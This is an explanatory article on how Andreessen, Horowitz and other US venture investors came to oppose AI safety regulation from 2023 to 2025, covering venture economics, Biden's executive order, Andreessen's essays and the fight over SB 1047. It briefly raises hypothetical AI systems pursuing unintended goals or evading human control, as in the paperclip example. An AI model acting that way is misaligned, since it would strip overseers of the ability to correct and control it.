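# Silicon Valley investors' political realignment against AI safety regulation, 2023–2025

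## Who were these investors, and what AI rules did they face in 2023?

Between 2023 and 2025 a group of prominent American venture capitalists, led by Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, became some of the most active opponents of AI safety regulation in the United States. AI safety regulation here means rules that aim to prevent severe harm from the most capable AI models, such as duties to test them, secure them or report on them to a government. Andreessen published essays against such rules in 2023. He and other investors fought a California safety bill, SB 1047, in 2024, and that summer several of them backed Donald Trump for president. In August 2025 Andreessen and Horowitz's firm helped launch Leading the Future, a network of political committees that spends on candidates who favour light, national AI rules. Several of these investors had earlier supported Democrats, as most people in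 the region where they worked still did.

### How a venture capital firm makes money

A venture capital firm pools outside money to buy stakes in young companies. The outside investors are mostly institutions. *16 Definitions on the Economics of VC* (Kupor, 2016), a guide written by a partner at Andreessen and Horowitz's firm, lists university endowments, foundations, pension funds, insurers, sovereign wealth funds and the offices that manage rich families' money. These investors commit capital to a fund that usually runs for ten years, plus a few possible extensions, and they have no say in what it buys. The firm's partners choose the companies and put in 1 to 3% of the capital themselves. The firm charges an annual fee based on the fund's size, and the partners usually take 20% of the profit.

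A few very large successes, which Kupor calls "home runs", bring in most of the returns. Suppose a $100 million fund puts $5 million into each of twenty startups. Nineteen fail, and the fund sells its stake in the twentieth for $300 million. Leaving fees aside, the fund's investors first get their $100 million back, then split the remaining $200 million with the partners, taking $160 million and leaving them $40 million. If all twenty companies had survived but returned only what the fund paid for them, the partners would have received nothing. A venture capitalist therefore cares a great deal about how big the biggest winner can grow. Advocates of AI safety regulation often point out that their rules would apply only to the largest and most expensive models, not to ordinary startups, but this is less reassuring to an investor whose whole fund depends on one startup becoming very large.

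The profit can also stay on paper for years. Until a startup goes public or finds a buyer, its rise in value is an unrealized capital gain, meaning a gain on an asset the owner has not sold, and the firm can only estimate it. Kupor gives the example of a $100 million fund that has sold one holding for $60 million and values the rest at $140 million. The partners may immediately take 20% of the $60 million, or $12 million. If the other holdings prove worthless, the fund has lost money overall and the partners must return the $12 million. This gap between paper wealth and cash explains why a Biden proposal to tax unrealized gains alarmed these investors in 2024.

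Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) opened in 2009 with $300 million. In January 2026, Horowitz (2026) announced in *Why Are We Here?* that the firm had raised more than $15 billion in new funds, over 18% of all venture capital allocated in the United States in 2025. Kupor put the entire American industry's fundraising for 2015 at about $28 billion. Most venture firms are too small to justify the expense of lobbying, since a favourable rule helps their rivals as much as it helps them. A firm with nearly a fifth of the market keeps enough of the benefit to make the expense worthwhile.

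The firm presents itself as an advocate for technology startups, which it calls "Little Tech" in contrast to large established companies, but its own interests extended beyond startups. Axios' *Tech leaders line up behind Trump* (2024) noted that Andreessen sat on Facebook's board and that a16z had invested in OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT and a close partner of Microsoft.

### The investors and their earlier politics

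Andreessen co-wrote Mosaic, the first widely used web browser, and co-founded Netscape before he turned to investing. He has backed candidates from both parties, though people often describe him as a Democrat who defected. He supported Bill Clinton, Al Gore, John Kerry and, in 2008, Barack Obama, then gave $100,000 in support of the Republican Mitt Romney in 2012. In 2016 he endorsed the Republican Carly Fiorina and, after she dropped out, Hillary Clinton. According to Business Insider's *Marc Andreessen on why he's supporting Clinton over Trump*, he cited science, free markets, trade and immigration as his reasons for backing Clinton. He framed these as a view from the technology industry, and immigration mattered because immigrants found so many startups. He was already judging candidates by what they would do for the industry, years before anyone in Washington proposed to regulate frontier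 models, the most capable AI models of their day.

Horowitz ran the software company Opsware, with Andreessen as its chairman, before the two founded a16z. His father, David Horowitz, had moved from the New Left of the 1960s to the pro-Trump right, but the son did not follow for a long time. Neither Ben Horowitz nor his wife Felicia gave to a Republican before 2022, according to the Washington Examiner's *Ben and Felicia Horowitz’s political pivot from liberal darlings to Trump backers*. By May 2024, Republican candidates and committees had received 82 of his 123 recorded federal donations. Horowitz had therefore been shifting his donations toward Republicans for about two years when both partners described themselves in July 2024 as long-time Democrats who were switching, as Fortune (2024) reported.

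David Sacks was chief operating officer of the payments company PayPal and in 2017 co-founded the venture firm Craft Ventures. He also co-hosts *All-In*, a podcast popular with startup founders. He gave $50,000 to Romney's campaign in 2012 and nearly $70,000 to Clinton's in 2016, and by 2022 he was raising money for Republican Senate candidates. In June 2024 he held a fundraiser for Trump at his San Francisco home that brought in $12 million, according to a campaign official cited in the Los Angeles Times' *In Silicon Valley, more support for Trump is trickling in*.

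Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal and of the venture firm Founders Fund, backed Trump much earlier. He is a libertarian who wrote a book with Sacks against campus multiculturalism in 1995, and he spoke for Trump at the 2016 Republican convention. In Semafor's *How Trump won, and Biden lost, part of Silicon Valley* (2024), a reporter who spent that election night calling politically connected people in the Valley remembers that it was almost impossible to find a Trump supporter in the industry.

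Joe Lonsdale, who co-founded the data company Palantir with Thiel and others, runs the venture firm 8VC. He was a Republican donor well before 2024, and in 2020 he moved his firm from California to Texas.

Garry Tan became head of Y Combinator in January 2023. Y Combinator is an accelerator, a firm that takes small stakes in hundreds of very young startups each year and coaches their founders. Tan's politics had mostly concerned San Francisco, where he was a moderate in a Democratic city. He supported the campaigns that recalled its district attorney and three school board members in 2022.

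Ron Conway, founder of the investment firm SV Angel and an early backer of hundreds of startups, is a longtime Democratic donor. He reportedly spent more than $1 million of his own money and raised millions more to help Democrats win the House of Representatives in 2018.

### What AI safety regulation meant in 2023

At the start of 2023, ChatGPT was a few weeks old and no federal law dealt specifically with severe harm from advanced AI models. Over the next ten months, people published open letters on the subject and then the president issued an order, but very little of what people proposed in that time became binding.

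In March the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, published a letter asking all AI laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. If the laboratories refused, the signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium. Elon Musk and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio signed, but no major laboratory paused. In May the Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, released a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Its signatories included the heads of three companies building the technology, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

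The idea that startup investors came to fear most, government licensing of AI, came up in the Senate hearings. On 16 May Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told a Judiciary subcommittee that Congress should set up an agency to license AI work above a certain level of capability, with the power to revoke licences. In September the subcommittee's leaders, the Democrat Richard Blumenthal and the Republican Josh Hawley, published a framework built around an independent licensing body. Congress never enacted it. Supporters of Altman's testimony thought OpenAI was being unusually frank about the danger of its own product. Critics saw regulatory capture, the bending of rules to serve the companies they should restrain, because a licence that OpenAI could easily afford might keep smaller rivals out.

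On 21 July, the White House announced voluntary commitments from seven companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Their promises included internal and external testing of their models before release and protection of unreleased model weights, the trained numbers that determine how a model responds. The commitments carried no penalties of their own.

Biden signed executive order 14110 on 30 October. The order was broad, with eight guiding principles that included civil rights, privacy and support for workers, and most of its instructions went to federal agencies. *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*, an entry in the AI policy database AGORA, classes the order as applying primarily to government rather than the private sector.

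The main exception is section 4.2 of *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023). In it, Biden used the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the president direct industry for national defence, to have the Commerce Department demand reports from companies developing "dual-use foundation models". Roughly, these are large general-purpose models that could pose a serious security risk, for instance by helping amateurs make biological weapons, automating powerful cyberattacks or evading human control. A developer had to report its training plans, who held the model's weights, how it protected both against theft, and how the model performed in red-team tests, in which testers deliberately try to draw out dangerous behaviour.

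Until the Commerce Department wrote its own definition, the duty applied to any model trained using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Models trained mainly on biological sequence data had a lower threshold, 10²³. Anyone with a computing cluster capable of 10²⁰ operations per second had to report that too. Running at its theoretical maximum, such a cluster would take about twelve days to reach 10²⁶. Outside researchers have estimated that training GPT-4, the best-known model of the day, took around 2 × 10²⁵ operations, about a fifth of the general threshold. At 2023 prices, a training run of 10²⁶ operations would have cost roughly $100 million in computing alone, and hardly any startup was near that scale.

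Section 4.2 only required companies to report. A company needed no licence or approval to train or release a model. It had to hand over test results, but the section did not require it to run the tests. Biden asked Commerce to study the risks and benefits of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and modify, and report back, but he did not forbid anyone to publish them. In the statement of principles, he promised to help small developers and to stop dominant firms from using their hold on chips, computing power and data against competitors, which is close to what a16z says it wants for Little Tech. Semafor judged that the order reflected a lot of collaboration with the industry.

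Investors who disliked Biden's order could still argue that it might expand. It let the Commerce Secretary change the technical threshold repeatedly without a vote in Congress. Its definition of a dual-use model starts at "tens of billions of parameters", a size that Meta's open-weight Llama 2 had already reached, so a later secretary who thought such models dangerous could have brought in many more developers. Computing was also getting cheaper every year, so a fixed threshold would in time have caught companies of ordinary size. The order did not last long enough to show whether these worries were sound, because Trump rescinded it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, as the Congressional Research Service notes in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

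### Two realignments

"Realignment" here means a lasting change of political side. These investors moved from supporting Democrats, or both parties, to supporting Trump. They also moved from having no public position on AI rules to organized opposition. This second change seldom reversed an earlier view, since in 2022 there were hardly any AI safety rules to support or oppose.

The investors' opposition to AI regulation and their shift toward the Republicans did not happen at the same time. Andreessen published his first long essay against AI regulation in June 2023, thirteen months before he announced his support for Trump, so the endorsement cannot explain the essay. Thiel and Lonsdale already supported Republicans. Sacks had switched to the Republicans by 2022, before AI rules were widely debated.

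Horowitz's political donations did not always follow his views on tech policy. In October 2024, less than three months after he came out for Trump, he told his staff that he and his wife would make a significant donation to Kamala Harris, a friend of more than ten years. In the same email, printed in Axios' *Scoop* (2024), he still called the Biden administration "exceptionally destructive on tech policy". a16z kept its position because the Harris campaign had not yet stated its intentions on Little Tech.

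Tan and Conway changed their stance on AI rules, or at least made it public, without changing party. Tan campaigned against SB 1047 from inside Democratic politics. Conway broke with Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, in August 2024 over its support for a Republican Senate candidate. In October 2025 he resigned from the Salesforce Foundation's board after the company's chief executive urged Trump to send the National Guard to San Francisco. Between those two events, he became one of the first backers of Leading the Future, alongside a16z and Lonsdale. Musk, by contrast, endorsed Trump in July 2024 but still supported AI regulation. He had signed the pause letter in 2023, and six weeks after the endorsement he said that California should probably pass SB 1047.

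## What did Andreessen argue about AI before he backed Trump?

Andreessen made his case against AI rules in two essays on a16z's website. *Why AI Will Save the World* (Andreessen, 2023) came out on 6 June 2023, three weeks after Sam Altman asked the Senate for a licensing agency. Later that month, Andreessen said he had written it because he thought a "hysterical freakout" had reached Washington, Brussels and other capitals, where the hysterics were louder than calmer people and were demanding laws (Shin, 2023, *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote 'Why AI will save the world'*).

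Andreessen begins the essay by arguing that intelligence improves almost everything people care about, from health and income to the way they settle conflicts, and that AI will add to everyone's intelligence. He expects every child to have a patient tutor and every scientist an able assistant, and he calls the spread of AI a moral obligation. He thinks people who fear AI have joined a moral panic like earlier ones over electric lighting, cars and radio. But he admits that some technologies have had bad results, so a moral panic does not prove that the fears are unfounded.

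### Baptists and bootleggers

Andreessen uses an idea from the economist Bruce Yandle to explain who wants AI rules. In 1983 Yandle pointed out that laws closing liquor stores on Sundays had the support of both Baptists, who wanted less drinking, and bootleggers, who wanted the Sunday customers. Andreessen illustrates the idea with Prohibition, the American ban on alcohol in the 1920s, and then applies it to AI. In his version, the Baptists sincerely believe that AI could cause a disaster, while the bootleggers are chief executives who would make more money if regulation protected them from startups and open-source competitors. He says the bootleggers usually win, and gives the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 as an example. Congress passed it after the financial crisis to deal with banks that were "too big to fail", and those banks are now much larger.

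This account fits Altman's licensing proposal fairly well but other proposals less well. For example, the reporting duty that Biden imposed that October applied to almost none of the startups trying to catch up with OpenAI.

Andreessen also leaves out the people who stand to make money if AI is not regulated. He writes that anyone who draws a salary or a grant for spreading alarm about AI is probably a bootlegger. By that standard, an investor in AI startups who campaigns against regulating them is probably one too. Alan Jacobs, a literary scholar, made much the same complaint in his marginal notes on Andreessen's essay. In Stratechery's *An Interview with Marc Andreessen about AI*, recorded in June 2023, the technology analyst Ben Thompson raised it more gently, saying that venture capitalists find it hard not to "talk their book", or promote what they own. Andreessen joked that Thompson's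 other guests were "pure as the driven snow". He gives a better answer in the essay, where he says that exposing people's motives is not enough and that their arguments deserve a reply on the merits.

### His replies to the five fears

Andreessen lists five fears about AI and calls one of them, that it will kill everyone, a category error. He argues that animals fight to survive because they evolved to, whereas AI is math and code that people build, own and control. AI "doesn't want, it doesn't have goals", he writes, because it is not alive, and it won't come alive any more than a toaster will.

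Researchers who worry that AI could cause human extinction do not generally expect it to come alive. A chess program is not alive, but it still works towards checkmate and gets around its opponent's attempts to stop it. Developers often train AI systems by rewarding success at a task, and they cannot always tell what a system has learned to aim for. *Savoring the AI Meal Without Being Eaten*, a rejoinder on the site of Point Nine, another venture capital firm, complains that Andreessen's only argument on the issue itself was that AI is not alive, and that he otherwise psychoanalysed his opponents. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who had interviewed Andreessen earlier in 2023, objected to the claim about control. He pointed out that the engineers who built the Chernobyl reactor did not want it to melt down, so building a machine does not guarantee control over it. Andreessen responded by blocking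 Patel on Twitter, according to the *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* entry on Kris Yotam's wiki.

He gave Thompson a fuller answer when asked about the paperclip problem, a thought experiment in which a superintelligent machine whose goal is to make paperclips turns the whole world into them, people included. According to Stratechery's transcript, Andreessen replied that such a machine would have to be clever enough to evade every human control and yet so stupid that it cared only about paperclips. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* Andreessen was criticising, thinks the two can go together, because how well a system pursues its goal is separate from what the goal is. Andreessen thought that chatbots had already disproved this, since they could discuss moral problems well. But a con artist can do that too, so it doesn't show that a system has good goals. Thompson also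 noticed that Andreessen was relying on a similar separation himself, because he expected machines to have superhuman intelligence but no will of their own. This is a real difficulty for Andreessen, because if intelligence brings sensible goals with it, then machines can have goals, and if it doesn't, a brilliant machine could have a terrible one.

Andreessen also objected that the fear of extinction is unscientific because the people who hold it offer no testable hypothesis. When Thompson asked what would change his own mind, Andreessen replied by asking whether today's systems were "seizing control of their computers and declaring themselves emperor of earth". That would be a very late warning sign, and the good behaviour of weak systems is poor evidence about strong ones. He then said that engineers should build a thing, test it, find the risks and work out how to contain them. Few advocates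 of AI safety regulation would disagree. Biden's order required the results of such tests, so part of the dispute is about whether the government should see them.

In the rest of his reply to this fear, he questions people's motives. He suggests that some of AI's inventors confess guilt to claim credit, that safety researchers "are paid to be doomers", and that concern about AI risk has become an apocalyptic cult in the San Francisco Bay Area. As evidence he cites the most extreme proposals, including airstrikes on data centres. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky had said that governments should be willing to bomb a data centre that broke an international ban, but hardly anyone else in the debate had gone that far.

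Andreessen also addressed the fear that AI will damage society by producing hate speech and misinformation. He drew on his experience with social media, where he had seen governments and activists press companies to remove more and more content. He accepted that every platform needs some restrictions, but he thought that any system for restricting speech will keep expanding, and he warned against letting the "thought police" control AI. He said this kind of control was called "AI alignment", but researchers worried about extinction had used that term for years to mean getting an AI system to do what its designers intend. By treating alignment as censorship, Andreessen made technical safety work look like a continuation of a political fight that many of his readers already cared about.

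Andreessen treats the fears about jobs and inequality as old economic mistakes. He argues that when machines make workers more productive, prices fall, people spend what they save on other things, and employers hire workers to make those things. He thinks this would hold even if AI took over all existing work. On inequality, he argues that the owner of a technology gets richest by selling it to everyone, as Tesla did when it moved from expensive sports cars to cheaper models. History so far is consistent with his argument about jobs, but there has always been some work that people could do more cheaply than machines. Neither argument has much to do with AI safety regulation, which concerns severe harm.

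Andreessen shares the last fear, that AI will make it easier for bad people to do bad things. He says that criminals, terrorists and hostile governments will find it useful. He answers that the crimes they would commit with it are already illegal, and that governments should use AI to defend against cyberattacks, biological weapons and terrorism. He argues that banning AI would not work because the mathematics is public and only a totalitarian state could stop people from using it.

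Andreessen has a point about a ban, but most AI safety regulation instead requires developers to test a dangerous model, secure it or report on it before anyone can misuse it. A murder law does little to deter a terrorist who expects to die in the attack. Defence may also be harder in some fields than in others. A software company can release a fix within days of finding a flaw, but making and distributing a vaccine takes months. Andreessen might reply that a testing rule would turn into a licence over time, as he thinks happened with speech rules. That is a reason to write the rule carefully, and perhaps to give it an expiry date, but it does not show the rule is useless.

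Beyond these five, he thinks the greatest risk is that China will dominate AI and spread its methods of controlling people around the world. He borrows his strategy, "We win, they lose," from Ronald Reagan's approach to the Soviet Union.

His policy plan follows from all this:

- Large AI companies should build as fast and aggressively as they can, but governments should not protect them from competition.
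- Startups should have the same freedom, with neither government help nor government-protected rivals.
- Open-source AI should spread freely, with "no regulatory barriers" of any kind.
- Governments and companies should work together to use AI for defence, and against disease, malnutrition and climate change.
- The United States and its allies should use the full power of their companies, scientists and governments to achieve global dominance in AI.

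Under Andreessen's plan, the government would fund, use and promote AI but have almost no power to restrain the companies that make it.

### "A form of murder"

*The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (Andreessen, 2023) appeared on 16 October 2023. It runs to about 5,200 words, mostly in paragraphs of one sentence, and covers energy, markets and population as well as AI. It has no policy plan. Its argument about AI goes roughly like this:

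1. Economic growth is the source of human welfare. A society that stops growing falls into infighting and decline.
2. Growth can come only from more people, more natural resources or better technology. Populations in rich countries are shrinking and resources are limited, so technology is the only source that lasts.
3. AI is a "universal problem solver". It could prevent deaths from disease, car crashes, pandemics and friendly fire in war.
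4. Slowing AI down therefore costs lives, and to let people die by preventing the AI that would have saved them is "a form of murder".

Economists would accept much of the first two steps. In standard growth theory, a country cannot keep raising its income per person just by adding machines; it also needs better technology. The third step is plausible too. Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023) judged that if Andreessen had stopped there, he would have had a powerful argument that slowing innovation is riskier than innovation itself.

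The last step counts only the deaths that AI prevents. As a rough illustration, about 60 million people die each year. If AI will eventually prevent a tenth of these deaths, a safety rule that delays it by one year leads to about 6 million deaths. That is a terrible loss, and it is easy to overlook because nobody can name the people who would have lived. But suppose there is also some chance that AI will kill all 8 billion people alive. On average, the delay saves more lives than it loses if it reduces that chance by more than 0.075 percentage points (6 million divided by 8 billion). Even if AI could prevent every death, this threshold would rise only to 0.75 points.

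The murder claim therefore holds only if the risk is almost zero or delay would do almost nothing to reduce it. Andreessen can argue for the first because he thinks the idea that AI will decide to kill people is superstition, and for the second because he thinks China would press ahead while Americans waited. But the argument then rests on these claims about risk, and calling delay "murder" doesn't support them. Someone who believes a year of extra safety work would cut the risk by one percentage point should reach the opposite conclusion by the same reasoning.

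Andreessen's concession about terrorists raises a similar problem, even leaving extinction aside. If people who slow AI are responsible for the deaths it would have prevented, then people who rush it must be responsible for the deaths it causes. Doctors and regulators face a smaller version of this choice with every new drug. Some patients die during trials, and critics often say regulators wait too long, but few would call a trial murder. Most of the measures discussed in 2023 would also have delayed AI by much less than a year. The pause letter asked for six months, and Biden's order required no delay.

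### What the 2% estimate measures

Andreessen also argues that technology companies benefit others far more than themselves. He cites an estimate by the economist William Nordhaus that the creators of a technology capture only about 2% of the value it produces, while the other 98% goes to society. Andreessen argues that this makes innovation "inherently philanthropic, by a 50:1 ratio".

Nordhaus made the estimate in 2004, using figures for American businesses outside farming from 1948 to 2001. He estimated that innovators kept 2.2% of the gain from new technology as profit above the normal return on their investment. Competitors copy a new product, its price falls, and most of the gain goes to the people who buy it. This supports Andreessen's point that the public usually benefits from new technology more than its inventors do. But the figure is an average over half a century of ordinary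 innovation, and it covers only how people divided the gains. It leaves out harms that the companies never paid for, such as pollution, and it cannot be used to judge the chance of a disaster that has not happened.

If a company keeps only a small part of the benefit from its product, it may also bear only a small part of the damage. Suppose an AI model is worth $100 billion to the world, of which its developer keeps $2 billion, and has a 1% chance of causing $20 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $200 billion, twice the benefit, so the world would be better off without the model. But a company cannot lose more than it is worth. If the developer is worth $50 billion, its expected loss is only $0.5 billion, much less than its $2 billion gain, so it has good reason to go ahead. The 2% figure is a good argument for encouraging innovation, but not for leaving a company alone when most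 of the risk falls on other people.

### Enemies and patron saints

Near the end of the manifesto, Andreessen lists his enemies, which he says are bad ideas, not bad people. He believes a "mass demoralization campaign" against technology has gone on for sixty years under names such as "existential risk", "sustainability", "trust and safety", "tech ethics" and "risk management". The list also includes bureaucracy, socialism, monopolies and regulatory capture.

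He is especially hostile to the Precautionary Principle, under which, in its strict form, nobody should introduce a new technology until they can show it is safe. He calls it "deeply immoral" and says its inventors wanted to stop civilian nuclear power, though historians more often trace it to West German environmental law of the 1970s, where air pollution was a major concern. Nuclear power is still his best example. He describes fission as an almost unlimited source of carbon-free energy, and coal smoke has certainly killed far more people than reactor accidents have. The example shows that too much caution can be deadly, but not that caution is always a mistake, and no reactor accident could have killed everyone.

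After his list of enemies, Andreessen names 56 "patron saints", whose work he recommends in place of footnotes. Most are economists, inventors and writers, from Adam Smith to Andy Warhol. The first two are the pseudonymous Twitter accounts @BasedBeffJezos and @bayeslord, whose owners helped found effective accelerationism, or e/acc, an online movement that began in 2022 and holds that technology, AI above all, should advance as fast as possible. The name plays on effective altruism, the charitable movement that had paid for much of the early research on AI safety. The founders of e/acc argue from physics that life and intelligence naturally spread by using more and more energy, and that people should help this along. The critical essay *The Religion of Techno Optimism* counts Andreessen as a member of the group, and says that he and his allies divide the world into believers and "decels",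 or decelerationists.

In the manifesto, Andreessen says he believes in accelerationism, which he defines as deliberately speeding up technological development. He takes the phrase "techno-capital machine" from the philosopher Nick Land, one of the manifesto's "patron saints". Land expected technology and capital to escape human control, and some effective accelerationists seemed untroubled by the idea of machines replacing people. Andreessen instead expects people to benefit. He says the machine "works for us" and hopes the human population will grow to 50 billion or more.

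### A political document?

Andreessen calls techno-optimism "a material philosophy, not a political philosophy", and says it has supporters on the left and the right. Meyer (2023) disagreed in *Marc Andreessen's 'Techno-Optimist Manifesto' is both political and utopian, despite his denials*. Andreessen has some defence against the charge of utopianism. He favours what the economist Thomas Sowell calls the constrained vision, which accepts people as they are and favours gradual improvement, and Levin (2024), a sympathetic critic, found him mostly resistant to utopian temptations. But he also wants to increase the energy use of everyone on Earth a thousandfold. He has since become more cautious about timing. In a16z's *Marc Andreessen on AI Winters and Agent Breakthroughs* (2026), he argues that both utopians and doomers expect the world to change too fast.

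In 2023 Andreessen had a political position on AI but had not yet tied it to a party. The manifesto's denial of politics is true in a narrow sense. He endorses no party or candidate in it, and he says that markets can pay for a welfare system that protects the vulnerable. Avoiding partisan politics had also been his only condition for the Stratechery interview that June. But he defends free markets, attacks central planning and rejects a universal basic income, and what a government may forbid a company to do is a political question.

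In a New York Times column quoted at length in New Savanna's *Ezra Klein on Andreesen's Reactionary Futurism* (2023), Ezra Klein described Andreessen's manifesto as "reactionary futurism", an older kind of politics that mixed contempt for modern society with hope for a technological future. Klein agreed that governments had regulated nuclear power too heavily. But he asked why Andreessen had ignored solar, wind and battery power, which had made great progress with the help of public policy, and he suspected that Andreessen had made heroes of the wrong people. He also thought the manifesto would undermine its own aims, because its contempt for so much of society would turn the public against growth.

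Andreessen could reply that he opposes obstruction, not public spending, and that regulations have delayed solar and wind farms too. This would fit his June plan, in which government and industry work together. But he would also be conceding Klein's main point that governments can speed up a technology as well as hold it back.

Karpf (2023), in *Why can't our tech billionaires learn anything new?*, objected to describing technological change only as faster or slower, arguing that society can influence its direction as well as its speed. If the biggest profits are in military uses, AI will develop differently than if they are in laboratory science. A government could speed AI up by spending heavily on chip production while also requiring checks for bias, patient privacy and existential risk. Karpf also thought Andreessen had confused pessimists with pragmatists. People who work in trust and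 safety are mostly technology workers themselves, and their job is to deal with the practical problems a product causes.

The best reply to Karpf comes from Friedrich Hayek, another of the patron saints. Hayek argued that no central authority can gather all the knowledge that buyers and sellers have about their own circumstances, so officials who try to steer an economy will usually do it badly. Andreessen uses this to argue that markets discipline companies better than governments do, because customers stop buying from a bad seller. This is a serious objection to officials choosing which uses of AI deserve to succeed. It applies much less well to catastrophic harm, because the victims of an engineered disease may not be customers of the company whose model helped make it, and so could not punish the company by shopping elsewhere.

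Some readers already agreed with Andreessen. In his introduction to *My long read Q&A with Marc Andreessen on the importance of techno-optimism*, the interviewer for the newsletter Faster, Please! said he had yet to find a word in the manifesto that he disagreed with.

### Open-weight models and the Biden order

Biden signed his executive order two weeks after the manifesto appeared, which gave a16z a specific policy to oppose. Within days, Andreessen, Horowitz and other investors, founders and researchers wrote to the president about open-weight models. They argued that the order defined a dual-use foundation model too broadly, and that small companies could face reporting requirements suited to large ones. The definition was broad, but no open-weight model at the time came close to the computing threshold that triggered reporting.

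In late 2023 a16z also sent written evidence to a House of Lords committee in Britain studying large language models. It defended open models, arguing that they encourage competition and that outsiders can inspect them. The usual objection is that AI models are "black boxes", because anyone can look at the numbers inside but nobody can fully explain how they lead to a particular answer. a16z told the committee that recent advances had resolved this problem, which was false. Researchers could explain only a few small parts of what happened inside a model.

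Andreessen had made the stronger case for open-weight models in June. They give students, startups and researchers access to a technology that a few large companies might otherwise control. They also save startups the cost of training a model, which helps a firm that invests in startups. The main argument against them is that developers cannot recall the weights after release and users can remove the safeguards. Those users could include the terrorists and hostile governments that Andreessen himself worried about, and Chinese companies can download the weights too. In early 2024, in Conversations with Tyler's *Marc Andreessen on AI and Dynamism*, he and the economist Tyler Cowen discussed why open source matters for national security. The United States might gain more if the world builds on American models than it loses by sharing them, but that depends on how dangerous the models are.

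### What the dates show

Andreessen published the June essay more than a year before he endorsed Trump and before Biden had taken any major step to regulate advanced AI, so it cannot have been a reaction to the executive order. He was responding to the pause letter, Altman's testimony, the European Union's draft AI Act and a general change of mood. The order gave him a new grievance, but he already held the view. The timing doesn't show whether he wrote out of conviction or financial interest, because a16z was already investing in AI companies, and he ended the essay by saying that he and his firm were thrilled to back the engineers who build AI.

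His position has changed little since. In the month the manifesto appeared, Horowitz and Andreessen (2023) answered listeners' questions about it in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto with Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz*, an episode that a16z reissued on 1 January 2026. In June 2026, seventeen months into Trump's second term, Andreessen still named regulation among the biggest barriers to progress, in a16z's *Beyond P(doom)* conversation (Andreessen and Girishankar, 2026).

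## How did venture investors fight California's SB 1047?

When Andreessen wrote his two essays, no American legislature had yet voted on the proposals he opposed. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, published an outline of a California bill in September 2023 to gather comments and introduced it as SB 1047 on 7 February 2024. The state Senate passed it in May by 32 votes to 1. Venture investors then campaigned against it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

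The two sides often seemed to be arguing about different bills, and sometimes they were discussing different versions of SB 1047. LegiScan's page on the bill, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), lists ten amended versions between March and August, so a claim that was right about one version could be wrong about the next.

### What the bill required

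The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) defined a covered model as one whose training took both more than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million worth of computing at average cloud prices. The operations threshold came from Biden's executive order, and no publicly released model had reached it.

The bill had a separate rule for fine-tuning, or training an existing model further on new data. A company that fine-tuned a covered model became responsible for the result if it used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations, at a cost of more than $10 million. The drafters intended the original developer to stay responsible after lighter changes.

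The bill addressed "critical harm", which included mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It also included mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, or from crimes that a model committed with little human oversight. The definition covered other harms of similar severity but excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could easily find elsewhere.

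A developer's duties followed the life of the model:

1. Before training, it had to protect the model against theft and misuse, build the ability to shut it down, and write a safety and security protocol. The protocol had to describe its tests and the conditions under which it would shut the model down. It had to publish a redacted copy.
2. Before release, it had to test whether the model could cause critical harm, keep records of the tests, and take reasonable care to add safeguards. It could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.
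3. From 2026, it had to hire an independent auditor every year. It also had to send the attorney general a signed statement of compliance each year and report any safety incident within 72 hours.

Only the attorney general could sue a developer for breaking these rules. If a violation caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or an imminent threat to public safety, the fine could reach 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and 30% for a later violation. For a $100 million model, that meant up to $10 million for the first violation and $30 million for a later one, in addition to any damages. The bill also protected employees who reported dangers and required operators of large computing clusters to check their customers' identities. Developers did not need a licence. They judged for themselves whether a model was safe to release, and the state could sue them if they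 had been careless.

In June and August, lawmakers made most of the changes that mattered to investors. On 5 June Wiener added the $100 million condition to keep startups outside the bill. On 18 June the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) removed a confusing exemption that would have let a developer escape most of the bill by certifying, before training a model, that it would have no hazardous capabilities. The California Chamber of Commerce had objected that nobody could know this before the model existed, and the committee agreed. The committee also made audits compulsory from 2028 and let a new state agency, the Frontier Model Division, change the computing threshold, but not the $100 million condition, starting in 2027.

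In August lawmakers dropped the planned agency and the threat of prosecution for perjury. They replaced a duty to give "reasonable assurance" of safety with a duty of reasonable care, a familiar and lower standard, and added the $10 million minimum for fine-tuning. But they brought the audits forward from 2028 to 2026. Wiener had worked on amendments with Anthropic, whose chief executive had called the bill premature in June. The company later judged the bill good on balance.

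### The campaign from June to August

Wiener asked Y Combinator for comments in 2023, before he introduced the bill, but the accelerator took no public position for months. In early June 2024 its head, Garry Tan, described a trip to Washington to speak for "little tech" and open-source AI, both of which *Why YC went to DC* (Tan, 2024) presents as a defence against dominant companies. Later that month Y Combinator sent lawmakers a letter against SB 1047, signed by more than 140 founders of AI startups (*‘Little Tech’ brings a big flex to Sacramento*, 2024). The letter placed responsibility for misuse "with those who abuse these tools, not with the developers who create them" (Silicon Republic, *Y Combinator rallies start-ups against California’s AI safety bill*). The signatories included companies in health care and finance (ITPro, *Lawmakers and startups lock horns over California AI legislation*),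 and few of them were likely to train a covered model.

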